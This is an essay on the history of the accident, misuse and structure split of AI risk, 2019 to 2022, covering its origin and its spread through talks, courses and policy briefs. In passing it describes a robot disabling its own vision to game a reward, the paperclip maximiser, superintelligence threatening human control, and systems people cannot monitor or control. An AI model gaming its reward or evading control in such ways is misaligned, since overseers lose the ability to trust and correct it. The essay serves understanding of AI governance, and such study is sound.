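# Accidents, misuse and structure: how AI policy writing took up a three-way split of AI risk, 2019 to 2022

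## The three kinds of risk and the 2019 article that set them out

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) for governments often sort its risks into three kinds. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Structural risk comes from AI changing people's surroundings and incentives, or from those incentives shaping how people build and use AI. This three-way split goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published on 11 February 2019.

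Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, with a research fellowship at Georgetown University. Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI governance covers the norms, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use AI. Governments had only recently taken an interest in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted nearly 20 national plans, Canada and France had launched an international panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the US Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe addressed their article to initiatives like these, many of which had a mandate to reduce risk. The article's contents, which are less tidy than its title suggests, partly explain how far the split had spread by the end of 2022 and why it suited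 policy readers.

### Misuse and accidents before 2019

By early 2019 analysts commonly divided AI risk into accidents and misuse. Karnofsky had used both labels in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained why the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy would make AI a priority. "Misuse risks" meant powerful technology in the wrong hands, and "accident risks" meant capable systems pursuing their assigned goals in unexpected and harmful ways. A month later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave machine-learning researchers a technical treatment of accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a 26-author report that came out of an Oxford workshop, covered misuse at length. It distinguished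 its subject, people who set out to do harm with AI, from the unintended harm that AI safety researchers studied. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the division "a prevailing approach in the field", which seems fair, at least for the circle they worked in.

Some threats fit neither heading. Brundage and colleagues expressly excluded indirect threats, such as mass unemployment, and "system-level threats", which come from the interaction of parties who mean no harm. These included competing groups cutting corners on safety to get ahead, and conflicts spiralling out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. They thought these threats urgent but left them to others. Dafoe was one of the 26 authors, and the Lawfare article acknowledges four others, including Miles Brundage. The article can reasonably be read as the same group returning to what they had set aside a year earlier.

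### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe began by restating the two existing categories, accidents and misuse. Their main example of misuse was the deepfake, a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording that someone could use to disrupt politics or automate phishing. They also mentioned drones that navigate and recognise targets by themselves, which an attacker could turn into mobile bombs. Analysts worried about misuse stress that AI is "dual-use", meaning that the same capability serves good and bad ends. They have therefore discussed ways to keep powerful capabilities from people who would abuse them, such as reviewing research before publication.

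The example of an accident is a self-driving car that collides with something because its software misunderstood its surroundings. The worry grows as companies put AI into vehicles, energy systems and other places where failure could do serious damage, and as the systems become too opaque for anyone to predict how they will fail. Researchers in this area try to make systems interpretable, so that people can partly understand what the algorithm is doing, and robust, so that an error or a new situation does not lead to catastrophe.

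Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not object to any of this work, but they complained that analysts who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain, at the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policy then focuses on that step too. Governments and companies write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culpable individuals to deter others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the chain is often much longer, with many more places where a government could intervene.

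The article illustrates the difference with a thought experiment about changing one person's behavior. An analyst of misuse imagines changing a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access to the technology, while an analyst of accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that changing one person would make the harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes instead that in many situations the level of risk would stay roughly the same whatever any one agent did. Social scientists would describe this as a contrast between agency and structure. The article compares the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, later explained the practical reason for this. Many different hikers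 could start the avalanche, so preventing it by stopping hikers would mean stopping every one of them.

The test is useful for thinking about a risk but less reliable for classifying it. "Roughly where it was" is a matter of degree, and the answer depends on which agent one picks. Replacing one engineer in a hurried company may change very little, while changing the chief executive's mind may change a great deal. The 2019 article claims only that the test shows most clearly where the different perspectives direct attention.

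### The railways in 1914

Their main illustration is the European railways at the time of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the railways helped to bring the war about and to widen it, because interlocking schedules forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended.

Armies moved by train, and whichever power finished mobilising first could strike first, so the general staffs had spent years perfecting timetables that fixed the hour, train and destination of every unit. France alone had to move nearly three million men on 4,278 trains, according to the National Archives in Britain, and no one could alter the plan once it had begun. Russia concluded that it could not mobilise only in part, so a move in support of Serbia became a full mobilisation on Germany's border. Germany then mobilised too.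 Each defensive plan looked like an attack to another country, and no one had time to find out whether it was. The German war plan also left little time to deploy the first troops, which severely restricted the chance of a diplomatic solution, according to Open University teaching material. Greater calm or care from the people running the railways would not have changed any of this.

Historians disagree about how far the railways caused the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor made the boldest claim, writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, quotes him and then gives the rival view, that conflicting alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. Mulligan (2016), in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, describes a debate of more than a century in which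 every consensus has proved fragile. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that the role of the railways remains in dispute and said that they were using the case to illustrate a broader point. It serves that purpose, because it makes it easy to see how a technology that works properly and is used without abuse might still raise the risk of disaster. It is much weaker evidence that such effects are large or common, and if the alliances caused the war, the railways are a rather modest example.

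### AI's effect on structure

One of the two questions in the 2019 article's structural perspective is whether AI could change political, social and economic conditions in ways that put pressure on decision-makers, even competent and well-meaning ones, to make damaging or risky choices.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's "second-strike" forces, the weapons with which it could still retaliate after an attack. States protect these forces by hiding them or moving them around. Some analysts fear that AI, together with other new technologies, will improve the collection and processing of data so much that one state could track another's missiles, submarines and command systems and perhaps destroy them. A government that doubts its forces would survive has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses them, even if its aims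 are purely defensive. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it "remains to be seen" how plausible this scenario is, and they did not estimate its probability.

Their other examples concern cyberspace and the economy. If AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into one another's networks in advance and to escalate quickly. In the economy, AI may favour big companies through increasing returns to scale, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell. They also listed questions for analysts to ask about any new technology: whether it blurs the difference between offensive and defensive acts, whether it makes competition look more like a winner-takes-all race, and whether it forces a choice between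 a system's safety and its performance.

These cases range from nuclear war to market concentration and have little in common apart from the mechanism. Karnofsky had already included a category of "other risks" that stem from the widespread use of AI, with no particular accident or misuse behind them. His main example was the effect of automation on employment and inequality. He gave such risks lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually, to be less extreme than accidents or misuse and to receive more attention already. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example, about second-strike forces, was a risk of this kind that could be sudden and catastrophic. This may be the article's most important addition to earlier work.

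### Structure's effect on AI

The other question is whether existing conditions cause risks from AI, including risks that look at first like plain accidents or misuse. The article's leading example is the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Engineers had switched off the self-driving car's emergency brake under pressure to make the project look good. Clarke and Whittlestone gave a similar example for misuse. Researchers need publications and a reputation, so they release models or the techniques for training them, which other people then use to produce misinformation on a large scale.

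Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that within one country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for every company at once by regulating and assigning legal liability. The usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. The problem is harder between countries because no legitimate authority stands above them all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on autonomous weapons. Policymakers like him knew that such weapons carried a serious risk of accidents, but Work thought the United States might still turn to them if its adversaries did so first and it was at a disadvantage against opponents "operating at machine speed". Better engineering would lower the risk of accidents in such a case, but countries would still be under pressure to accept the risk that remained.

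Asking how AI affects structure adds new harms to the list, such as a nuclear war in which no AI system launches a weapon. These harms could reasonably be called a third category. Asking how structure affects AI mostly gives a fuller explanation of harms already on the list, such as car crashes, which does not make them a new kind of harm.

### Social scientists, norms and institutions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made two general recommendations. The first was to involve a wider group of people in AI policy. Those concerned with misuse were looking to experts in biotechnology and other dual-use fields, while those concerned with accidents were looking to machine-learning scientists and engineers, and many initiatives had added ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians as well, since many of them spend their careers studying outcomes such as war, segregation and climate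 change, which can come about without anyone wanting them. They admitted that few might be available, because social scientists outside economics had been slow to take an interest in AI. Both men studied international politics, so they were also arguing for the inclusion of their own field, but the recommendation does follow from their earlier argument.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked policymakers to spend more time on collective norms and institutions. If the situation pushes everyone towards risky behaviour, a single company or country that restrains itself may achieve little, so people have to change course together. To do that, they must agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, and they need the technical means to monitor those lines and enough political will to punish violations credibly. Even then, they may fail. Because so much is required, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued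 for starting while things were calm. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rival states can sometimes cooperate in this way. They proposed no particular treaty or agency for AI.

### A title with three nouns

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" proposes a structural perspective that analysts should use to "complement their focus on misuse and accidents". It applies that perspective to an accident when discussing how structure affects AI. The title alone suggests three separate categories of risk, but GovAI's web page for the article reproduces the passage about the perspective, so readers could find it without reading the whole article.

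Still, the article gives some support to the simpler reading, in which structure is a third category of risk. It introduces structure by pointing to "other kinds of risk" that do not fit under accidents or misuse, and near the end it refers to "structural risks" as though these were a recognisable group. Clarke and Whittlestone would later insist that structure was "first and foremost" a perspective. Anyone planning work on AI who treats structure as a category can ask how much of the total risk is structural and how many people should work on it. Those questions make little sense if structure is a perspective, because every accident and every misuse has incentives behind it to some degree. The three-way split is therefore a simplification of the article, although the article's title also suggests three categories.

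### Misalignment and existential risk

The article does not use two terms that matter a great deal to many of its later readers. One is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the basic problem with an imaginary office robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot disables its vision so that it cannot find any messes, and so does very well by the measure it was given without any malfunction.

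The same kind of error could be much worse in a far more capable system. Open Philanthropy's early write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that manages a factory, aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The danger in the story comes from the AI's single-minded pursuit of the precise but flawed goal that people programmed, not from a misunderstanding of what they want. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) distinguishes misuse, in which humans use AIs to do bad things, from misalignment, in which AIs decide to do them on their own.

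Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained it to a student audience in 2022 as the risk of an event that could destroy "the entire future". The term describes how bad an outcome would be, while misalignment is one possible cause of a bad outcome. A misaligned cleaning robot would not pose an existential risk, but a large enough war might, even if no AI system had unintended goals. Amodei and colleagues counted wrong objectives among accidents, but later writers did not all classify misalignment as an accident risk.

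### What counts as taking up the split

The best evidence that a later author took up the split is a citation of the Lawfare article, though a passing footnote is weaker evidence than a paragraph that works with the argument. The next best is a text that uses accident, misuse and structural risk together without citing anyone. Its author may well have picked up the trio from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, or from someone who had read them, but could also have found it elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's undated page on AI as a focus area, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists risks from "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects" and refers readers to Karnofsky's 2016 post for the reasons. That is very nearly the same trio, and its source is three years older than the Lawfare article.

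A text that uses only one or two of the categories is the weakest evidence of the 2019 article's influence. "Accidents" and "misuse" were common terms before February 2019, so a paper that discusses only those two is no sign of influence. An interest in competition and incentives is not much stronger evidence by itself. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, had separated misalignment risks from "strategic risks", which concern how influential actors will react to advanced AI, and Brundage and colleagues had mentioned the race to the bottom on safety as a topic they would not cover. A writer who worried about such a race in 2020 could have got the idea from either source.

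## How research groups and courses took up the split

In its first years, the three-way split spread mainly through talks, teaching material and one long essay, and most of the people who spread it worked at GovAI or close to it. Some sorted risks into all three categories of accident, misuse and structure. Others used only one part, such as the idea of structural risk, or cited the Lawfare article in passing.

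### The research agenda of August 2018

Six months before the Lawfare article, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for newcomers to the field, described the problems of AI governance at length without using the split. It named four sources of catastrophic risk. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule much more robust. Great powers could fight a nuclear war, either because AI gave one of them a reason to strike first or because a crisis escalated faster than humans could manage. Developers could build superhuman systems that were not fully aligned with human values. Even if the world avoided all three, competition could gradually force people to give up the things they care about, which Dafoe called value erosion.

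Neither the agenda's introduction nor its table of contents divides risks into accident, misuse and structure. The four sources are mostly outcomes to avoid, while the split concerns how a harm comes about, so one does not replace the other. A nuclear war, for example, could start through a malfunction, a deliberate attack or the pressure on both sides to move first. Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and explained them by comparing the task to building a city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might come into conflict, and research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan.

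The agenda is best read as background to the split, though, because it already contains much of the reasoning behind structural risk. Dafoe described the four risks as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible. He expected misaligned systems to be much more dangerous if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety measures probably take time and resources. He wanted researchers to ask whether a new capability favours attack over defence and whether it rewards whoever moves first, questions close to those he and Zwetsloot put to analysts in 2019. He also thanked Zwetsloot for his help with the agenda.

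### Eight structural sources of risk, January 2019

Dafoe presented the split five weeks before Lawfare published it, at a conference in Puerto Rico on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many different domains. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, hosted the conference. Its programme, *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019), lists his talk on 5 January.

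In his slides, Dafoe, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, credited the idea to joint work with Zwetsloot. One slide, headed "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence", shows only the words "Accidents" and "Misuse". The next adds eight "structural sources of risk":

- diffuse harms and benefits
- high uncertainty
- a fast-moving, dynamic problem
- irreversible achievements
- unclear responsibility
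- dual use and broad availability
- a highly technical subject
- competitive incentives

The same eight items appear near the start of the talk as "Governance Properties of AI", where Dafoe used them to explain why governing AI would not be easy. They are slightly awkward as a third category beside accidents and misuse, because an accident is an event, whereas "highly technical" describes the subject. Some of the eight also directly affect the two older categories. Broad availability makes misuse harder to prevent, and unclear responsibility gives developers less reason to prevent accidents. On these slides, structure looks more like a set of reasons why harms of any kind are hard to prevent than like a third kind of harm. Competitive incentives come closest to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe later stressed in print.

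Another slide sorts the subject differently, dividing the political challenges of near-term AI into domestic politics, international political economy, international security and the "politics of algorithms", which includes privacy and fairness. According to a note, competition, especially between great powers, makes many of these challenges worse. The talk made full use of the three-way split, but Dafoe was one of its originators and was presenting work in progress, so this hardly counts as adoption.

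The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported that it had taken part in the Puerto Rico conference (CSER 2019). Some of the people who later used the split, or complained that too few others did, could therefore have heard about it there before they could read about it.

### A worksheet for students, November 2019

The split was being taught within the year. In November 2019 Jeffrey Ding, who had written a study of China's AI strategy published by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, used it in a worksheet for students in Oxford. He worked through a cyber example under accident, misuse and structure in turn, then asked the students to invent their own division.

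This was full use of the split, and a sensible way to teach it. If a single area of technology raises all three sorts of risk, the headings describe ways harm can arise, and areas such as cyber operations or self-driving cars don't each belong under just one. Asking for an alternative also suggests that Ding saw the split as one useful division among several. Readers who later met it in summaries and slides had less encouragement to see it that way.

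### Dafoe's essay of September 2020

After the Lawfare article, the fullest statement of the split came from Dafoe himself. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe (2020) argued for working on AI governance. He wrote mainly for longtermists, who give great moral weight to how the far future turns out. Many of them already worried about a rather specific danger from AI, and Dafoe wanted them to take a wider range of dangers seriously. He described three perspectives on what advanced AI might be like before turning to accidents, misuse and structure.

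From the superintelligence perspective, the main challenge is an AI agent vastly more capable than any human. Such an agent could threaten human control and existence, so people who hold this view put great weight on making it safe and aligned with human values. The perspective is most useful if AI progress is sudden. Dafoe added two problems that engineers could not solve alone. Developers who believe they are in a winner-takes-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners, and whoever succeeds must decide how to share control of the system and the wealth it produces.

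The ecology perspective replaces the single agent with a diverse, global population of AI systems, some of which may resemble agents and others services or corporations. Dafoe drew his examples from Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler. Hanson had described a world in which machine agents displace biological humans economically, without a single moment when a superintelligence takes over. Drexler had argued that many narrow but superhuman services are more likely than one general intelligence, and easier to build safely.

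In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, comparable to steam power, electricity or computers. Even mundane AI could reduce labour's share of income, make surveillance cheaper, concentrate markets in a few companies, shift military power and undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe thought this perspective was closest to the view of most economists and policy analysts. He did not ask readers to choose one perspective. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence still needs to know how more ordinary AI may have changed politics and the economy by the time superintelligence arrives.

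Dafoe connected these perspectives to the split by saying that people who think about superintelligence usually see risk as misuse or accidents, while the ecology perspective and especially the general-purpose one draw attention to structural risks. He seems to have hesitated over how strongly to put this, since his own copy of the essay has "many" analyses from the superintelligence perspective working this way and the Future of Humanity Institute's version has "most". The connection is loose, because the race between developers that he described under superintelligence is also a structural problem.

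#### Accidents that someone could have prevented

The essay defines accidents as unintended harms "which in principle the developers of the system could have foreseen or prevented", whereas in the Lawfare article they came from systems behaving in unintended ways. Misuse keeps its earlier meaning. Dafoe wrote that responsibility for both accidents and misuse falls on a person or group who could have averted the harm with better motivation, more caution or greater technical competence.

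This gives accidents and misuse something in common that the earlier definitions did not spell out, and it sharpens the contrast with structure. But if a system causes harm that its developers could neither have foreseen nor prevented, the harm does not fit the new definition of an accident, even if nobody misused the system and no competitive pressure was involved. The words "in principle" make this gap smaller, since developers can in principle prevent almost any failure by not building the system, but then nearly everything that goes wrong with an AI system is an accident. How much the definition excludes depends on how much foresight one expects of developers, which Dafoe did not specify.

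He illustrated structural risk with the combustion engine. He listed urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change among the risks it brought, and wrote that it is hard to blame any one individual or group for negligence or malign intent. As in the 2019 thought experiment, changing one person's behaviour would probably not have averted the harm. A technology's effects may be diffuse, uncertain and delayed, so the people affected cannot easily bargain over them in advance, and existing institutions often handle them badly.

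The engine example is broader than the railways of 1914 and does not depend on a disputed account of how a war began. Climate change and urban sprawl fit the description of structural risk very well, since millions of people contributed a little to each by driving. Blitzkrieg fits it badly, because the governments that launched such attacks had intentions that are easy to fault. But nobody in particular chose that engines would make fast offensive warfare possible, or that other countries would have to prepare for it. So even in Dafoe's own list, structural risk and deliberate wrongdoing sometimes describe different parts of the same event.

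He concluded that people need all three "lenses" to govern AI well, adding structural risks to misuse and accidents. The word "lens" keeps the idea of a perspective, but the Future of Humanity Institute's version puts the passage under the heading "Misuse Risks, Accident Risks, Structural Risks", which suggests three categories, as the 2019 title did.

#### What the split was for

Dafoe used the split to argue about where people should put their effort. Anyone who expects one machine agent to gain a decisive advantage soon should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it, and help them to have good culture, safety expertise and organisation. People who give more weight to structural risk may think the total danger is just as high, but will expect it to be spread over many more scenarios. The opportunities to reduce it are also spread out, so the work needs a wider range of people,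 including social scientists and policymakers.

Dafoe argued that diffuse social harms can be existential risk factors, which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe indirectly. He was answering the objection, which some longtermists would make, that such harms, however bad, are unlikely to end humanity. He argued that a factor can matter as much as a direct cause, and gave the example of cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. The example shows that indirect causes deserve attention in general. It does not show whether AI's effects on, say, inequality raise the risk of extinction by much, and Dafoe offered no estimate.

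He did describe five pathways that the ecology and general-purpose perspectives bring out:

- **Nuclear instability.** Besides the threat to second-strike forces that the 2019 article described, autonomous weapons could let a conflict escalate in a flash.
- **Power transitions.** Technology can change the balance between countries. A rising power cannot easily promise not to exploit its future strength, which may tempt a declining one to fight early.
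- **Inequality and authoritarianism.** Displaced workers, winner-takes-all markets and cheap surveillance could make the world less equal and less democratic, perhaps permanently.
- **Epistemic security.** Polarisation and manipulation could make democracies worse at deliberating, and so worse at managing advanced AI.
- **Value erosion.** Intense competition pushes decision-makers to sacrifice safety when safety costs them performance, and the same pressure applies to anything else they value.

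Value erosion is the most general of the five and had already appeared in the 2018 agenda. Competition does not always reduce safety, though, since customers sometimes pay more for a safer car. The value erosion argument is strongest for kinds of safety that give no competitive advantage, especially where a failure would hurt people who never bought the product.

The rest of the essay is about how research does good, which is relevant to how the split spread. Dafoe rejected what he called the product model, in which research is valuable mainly because it answers specific questions. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from other things, such as training researchers, building networks and giving thoughtful people the authority to be heard. He thought any blueprint for international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail. He considered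 it more useful to have competent people ready when decisions had to be made, as a few scientists had been in the 1945 and 1946 talks on nuclear weapons. On this view, courses for newcomers were among the most valuable things the field could produce, and one of them soon assigned the essay.

### The Cambridge courses, 2021 and 2022

The AGI Safety Fundamentals course began as an attempt to structure a reading group. EA Cambridge ran it online, using a curriculum designed by Richard Ngo. EA Cambridge is a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good they can. A trial in early 2021 had ten participants, all leaders of local AI safety groups. The organisers then opened applications, expecting about 50, and received more than 250. They accepted 168 people for the summer of 2021, with 28 facilitators, and about 120 attended at least three-quarters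 of the discussions.

In October 2021 Ngo published a revised curriculum for a round to run from January to March 2022, with participants meeting in groups of four to six. The last of the seven weeks of discussion covered AI governance. Its first core reading was Dafoe's 2020 essay, which was estimated to take 25 of the week's 125 minutes of reading. The essay was followed by a paper by Jesse Clifton on cooperation and conflict, Luke Muehlhauser's account of Open Philanthropy's grants in the field, and Nick Bostrom's argument that some new technology may eventually prove catastrophic by default.

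This put the split in front of a sizeable group of people early in their careers, but it counts as partial use at most. Ngo recommended the essay as a thorough overview and for its account of field-building, but his summary did not mention accidents, misuse or structure. He organised the earlier weeks, on what might go wrong, around misaligned goals and how they could lead to catastrophe. A student could have finished the course understanding misalignment in detail but knowing little about structural risk. The attendance figures come from the summer round, before the October list, so they indicate the size of the programme but not how many people read the essay.

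There was demand for more teaching on governance. In the summer of 2021 the organisers had already replaced the last three weeks with a short governance curriculum for some groups, and a separate course followed late that year. Its announcement, *AI Governance Course*, described an 11-week online programme of two to four hours a week, with eight weeks of readings and discussions, talks by guest speakers, and a four-week project. The organiser later deleted most of the details, including the reading list, as outdated. The October curriculum is therefore stronger evidence of what the Cambridge programme taught about the split than what remains of the announcement.

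### Belfield's talk, February 2022

In February 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, used the split to organise an introductory talk to EA Cambridge on how AI governance could go wrong. He opened with three pictures: paper clips for accidents, some "very bad men" for misuse and a nuclear war for structure. He told his listeners that people generally divide the risk this way, and he credited Zwetsloot and Dafoe. This is probably the clearest case of adoption by someone outside GovAI in these years.

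Belfield also added something. He applied each of the three headings twice, to the near term and to the long term:

| | Near term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A cleaning robot that causes damage; the algorithm that awarded British school grades in 2020 | Very capable systems with goals that do not match human values |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, drone swarms, surveillance by authoritarian governments | People using AI to kill on a large scale or to lock in their own values |
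| Structure | Automated systems that set off a crisis by interacting | Conflict or wasteful competition between powerful AI systems |

The table shows that the split does not depend on how advanced AI becomes. People worried about school grades and people worried about extinction can use the same three words, which was useful for a speaker who wanted to present AI governance as one broad field.

Belfield's account of structure differed from the one in the Lawfare article. His main example was the "flash crash", when share prices fell suddenly and recovered, apparently because many automated trading programs had interacted. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, had suggested that a "flash war" might begin the same way. Belfield asked his audience to imagine automated defence systems on the border between North and South Korea reacting to each other faster than anyone could intervene.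 He said this would be neither an accident nor misuse, because the problem came from the interaction between the systems.

That is debatable, because two weapons systems that start a war nobody wanted are behaving in unintended ways, and their developers could in principle have foreseen it, so the case meets both of Dafoe's definitions of an accident. Why two governments would put such systems on a tense border is a more clearly structural question, and the answer would involve their fear of each other. Belfield also used the term "structural" in a somewhat different sense from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who had been mainly concerned with pressure on people, whereas Belfield's "structural or systemic risks" were mostly about machines affecting one another.

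### The handbook chapter

Dafoe himself relied on the split less over time. His chapter *AI Governance*, which opens *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* and has references up to 2022, returns to four clusters of risk much like those of 2018: inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; great-power war; the problems of control, alignment and political order; and value erosion from competition. It does not sort risks under accident, misuse and structure. It uses the split only in part, citing the Lawfare article once in this discussion as the source for the "structural risk" that a race will lead competitors to cut corners on safety.

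The three perspectives of 2020 changed too. Dafoe now offered three theoretical lenses, which treat AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. In 2020 he had used "lens" for misuse, accidents and structure. In the chapter, he applies it to the technology and considers what people can learn from similar earlier cases, such as the printing press or the military general staff.

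The idea behind structural risk nevertheless gets its most formal treatment here, in a discussion of how much danger rival states would accept in a race for AI. Dafoe started from the war of attrition, a game in which two players keep raising the risk or losses of a conflict until one gives up. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, each player can expect to lose a third of what the prize is worth to it. Dafoe reasoned that if leaders saw losing the race as comparable to a nuclear war, they should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war to win it. The third is an average, so some players in such a game would go further.

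Both players in the model are rational and neither makes a mistake, yet together they expose the world to a large risk. The Lawfare article makes the same point without numbers in its avalanche comparison. Dafoe drew some comfort from the result, because the players stop short of the bottom, but he expected a real race to be worse. Leaders would be playing the game for the first time. They might be overconfident, or care about beating their rival for its own sake. They might not be able to see how much risk the other side was taking, and each side could sincerely believe its own systems were safer and take further risks in response.

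Dafoe considered two kinds of remedy. One side can slow down alone, though this may encourage its rival to become more ambitious, or both sides can agree on limits. An agreement requires enough inspection to reassure each side, but not so much that it exposes either side's weaknesses to the other. The 2019 article had advised work on norms and institutions, and Dafoe explained much more specifically why such work is hard.

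### Whether the split lasted

By 2023 at least one governance course had dropped the texts that carried the split. The core readings in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a list that draws heavily on material from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, include neither the Lawfare article nor the 2020 essay. They do include Dafoe's 2018 agenda, which predates the split, in the seventh week. The course began with catastrophic risks and the difficulty of making AI safe, then moved on to standards, non-proliferation and international agreements. That order follows the actions governments might take, and does not obviously require a theory of how harms arise.

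Many of the same people were still on the list, but students read Zwetsloot on the competition for technical talent, Sam Clarke on careers and Ben Garfinkel on cryptography. They also read an article by Karnofsky on racing "through a minefield", which describes a structural worry without calling it one. Some of the assigned texts may well use the three-way split in passing, but the course no longer gave it a place of its own, as the Cambridge curriculum had done by opening its governance week with Dafoe's essay. The handbook chapter has been used in teaching for longer. Kristian Repo prepared a copy of it for a governance course in the autumn of 2025, where students would have met structural risk as one idea in a discussion of competition.

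The three-way split may not have spread far even among specialists. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023), a machine-learning researcher, complained in January 2023 that most people still did not see existential risk from AI as largely structural. He said he was "shocked and amazed and dismayed" that this was true even of people working on AI safety. He had no survey to support this, but he would have had little reason to attack the old two-way division if everyone had already adopted the three-way one. Belfield's remark a year earlier that people "generally" used the three-way split was probably true of the people he worked with.

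### A small circle

Between 2019 and 2022, nearly everyone who used the split in research groups and courses had some connection with its authors. GovAI lists the article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe among its research papers. Dafoe wrote the slides, the essay and the handbook chapter. Ding published through the same Oxford institute and later wrote with Dafoe. Clarke and Whittlestone took many of their clarifications from a talk by Zwetsloot, and thanked Garfinkel for a conversation and Dafoe for comments on a related piece. In Cambridge, the group that ran the AGI safety course also invited Belfield to speak, and Belfield had been at the Puerto Rico conference.

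Belfield comes closest to being an outside adopter of the split. He worked at another university, in a centre with its own research programme, and chose the split as the framework for a general introduction. But his centre, CSER, had collaborated with the Oxford groups for years, and he counted the 2018 report on malicious use, which Dafoe also signed, as partly his own work. None of the talks, courses and essays from these years shows a researcher with no link to Oxford or Cambridge adopting the split from the published article alone.

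Close ties like these are normal in a young field, because the few people who work in it know one another. A small group can still have a wide influence through teaching, and the Cambridge programme reached well over a hundred people in a single summer. Students seldom cite where they learned a set of terms, so some of the spread would leave no trace. The documents do support the modest claim that, by the end of 2022, the split was a familiar teaching device in a few connected institutions, some of which were also sending submissions to governments. By then, its best-known author was already organising his own work in other ways.

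## What reached governments: reports and submissions

People who used the three-way split to teach newcomers mostly left it out when they wrote to governments. Much of what they wrote went to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress had told to produce a voluntary framework to help companies and public bodies manage AI risks. NIST invited comments on successive versions between 2021 and 2023, and groups in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley responded. Because NIST revised the text after each round, readers can compare what these groups asked for with what it eventually published.

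### CSET's brief on accidents

Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* (July 2021) explained to American policymakers how AI systems fail and what the government could do about it. Zachary Arnold was a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Helen Toner was its director of strategy. Toner had co-written the 2018 report on malicious use with 25 others, and Zwetsloot was a research fellow at Georgetown when the Lawfare article came out. Arnold and Toner therefore probably knew of the three-way split, but they did not cite the article. They gave misuse one short paragraph, which mentioned drone swarms and authoritarian governments that discriminate by algorithm, and agreed that such risks deserved attention. The rest of the brief is about accidents.

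Arnold and Toner divided accidents by what goes wrong with the system, following a scheme from DeepMind's safety team. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

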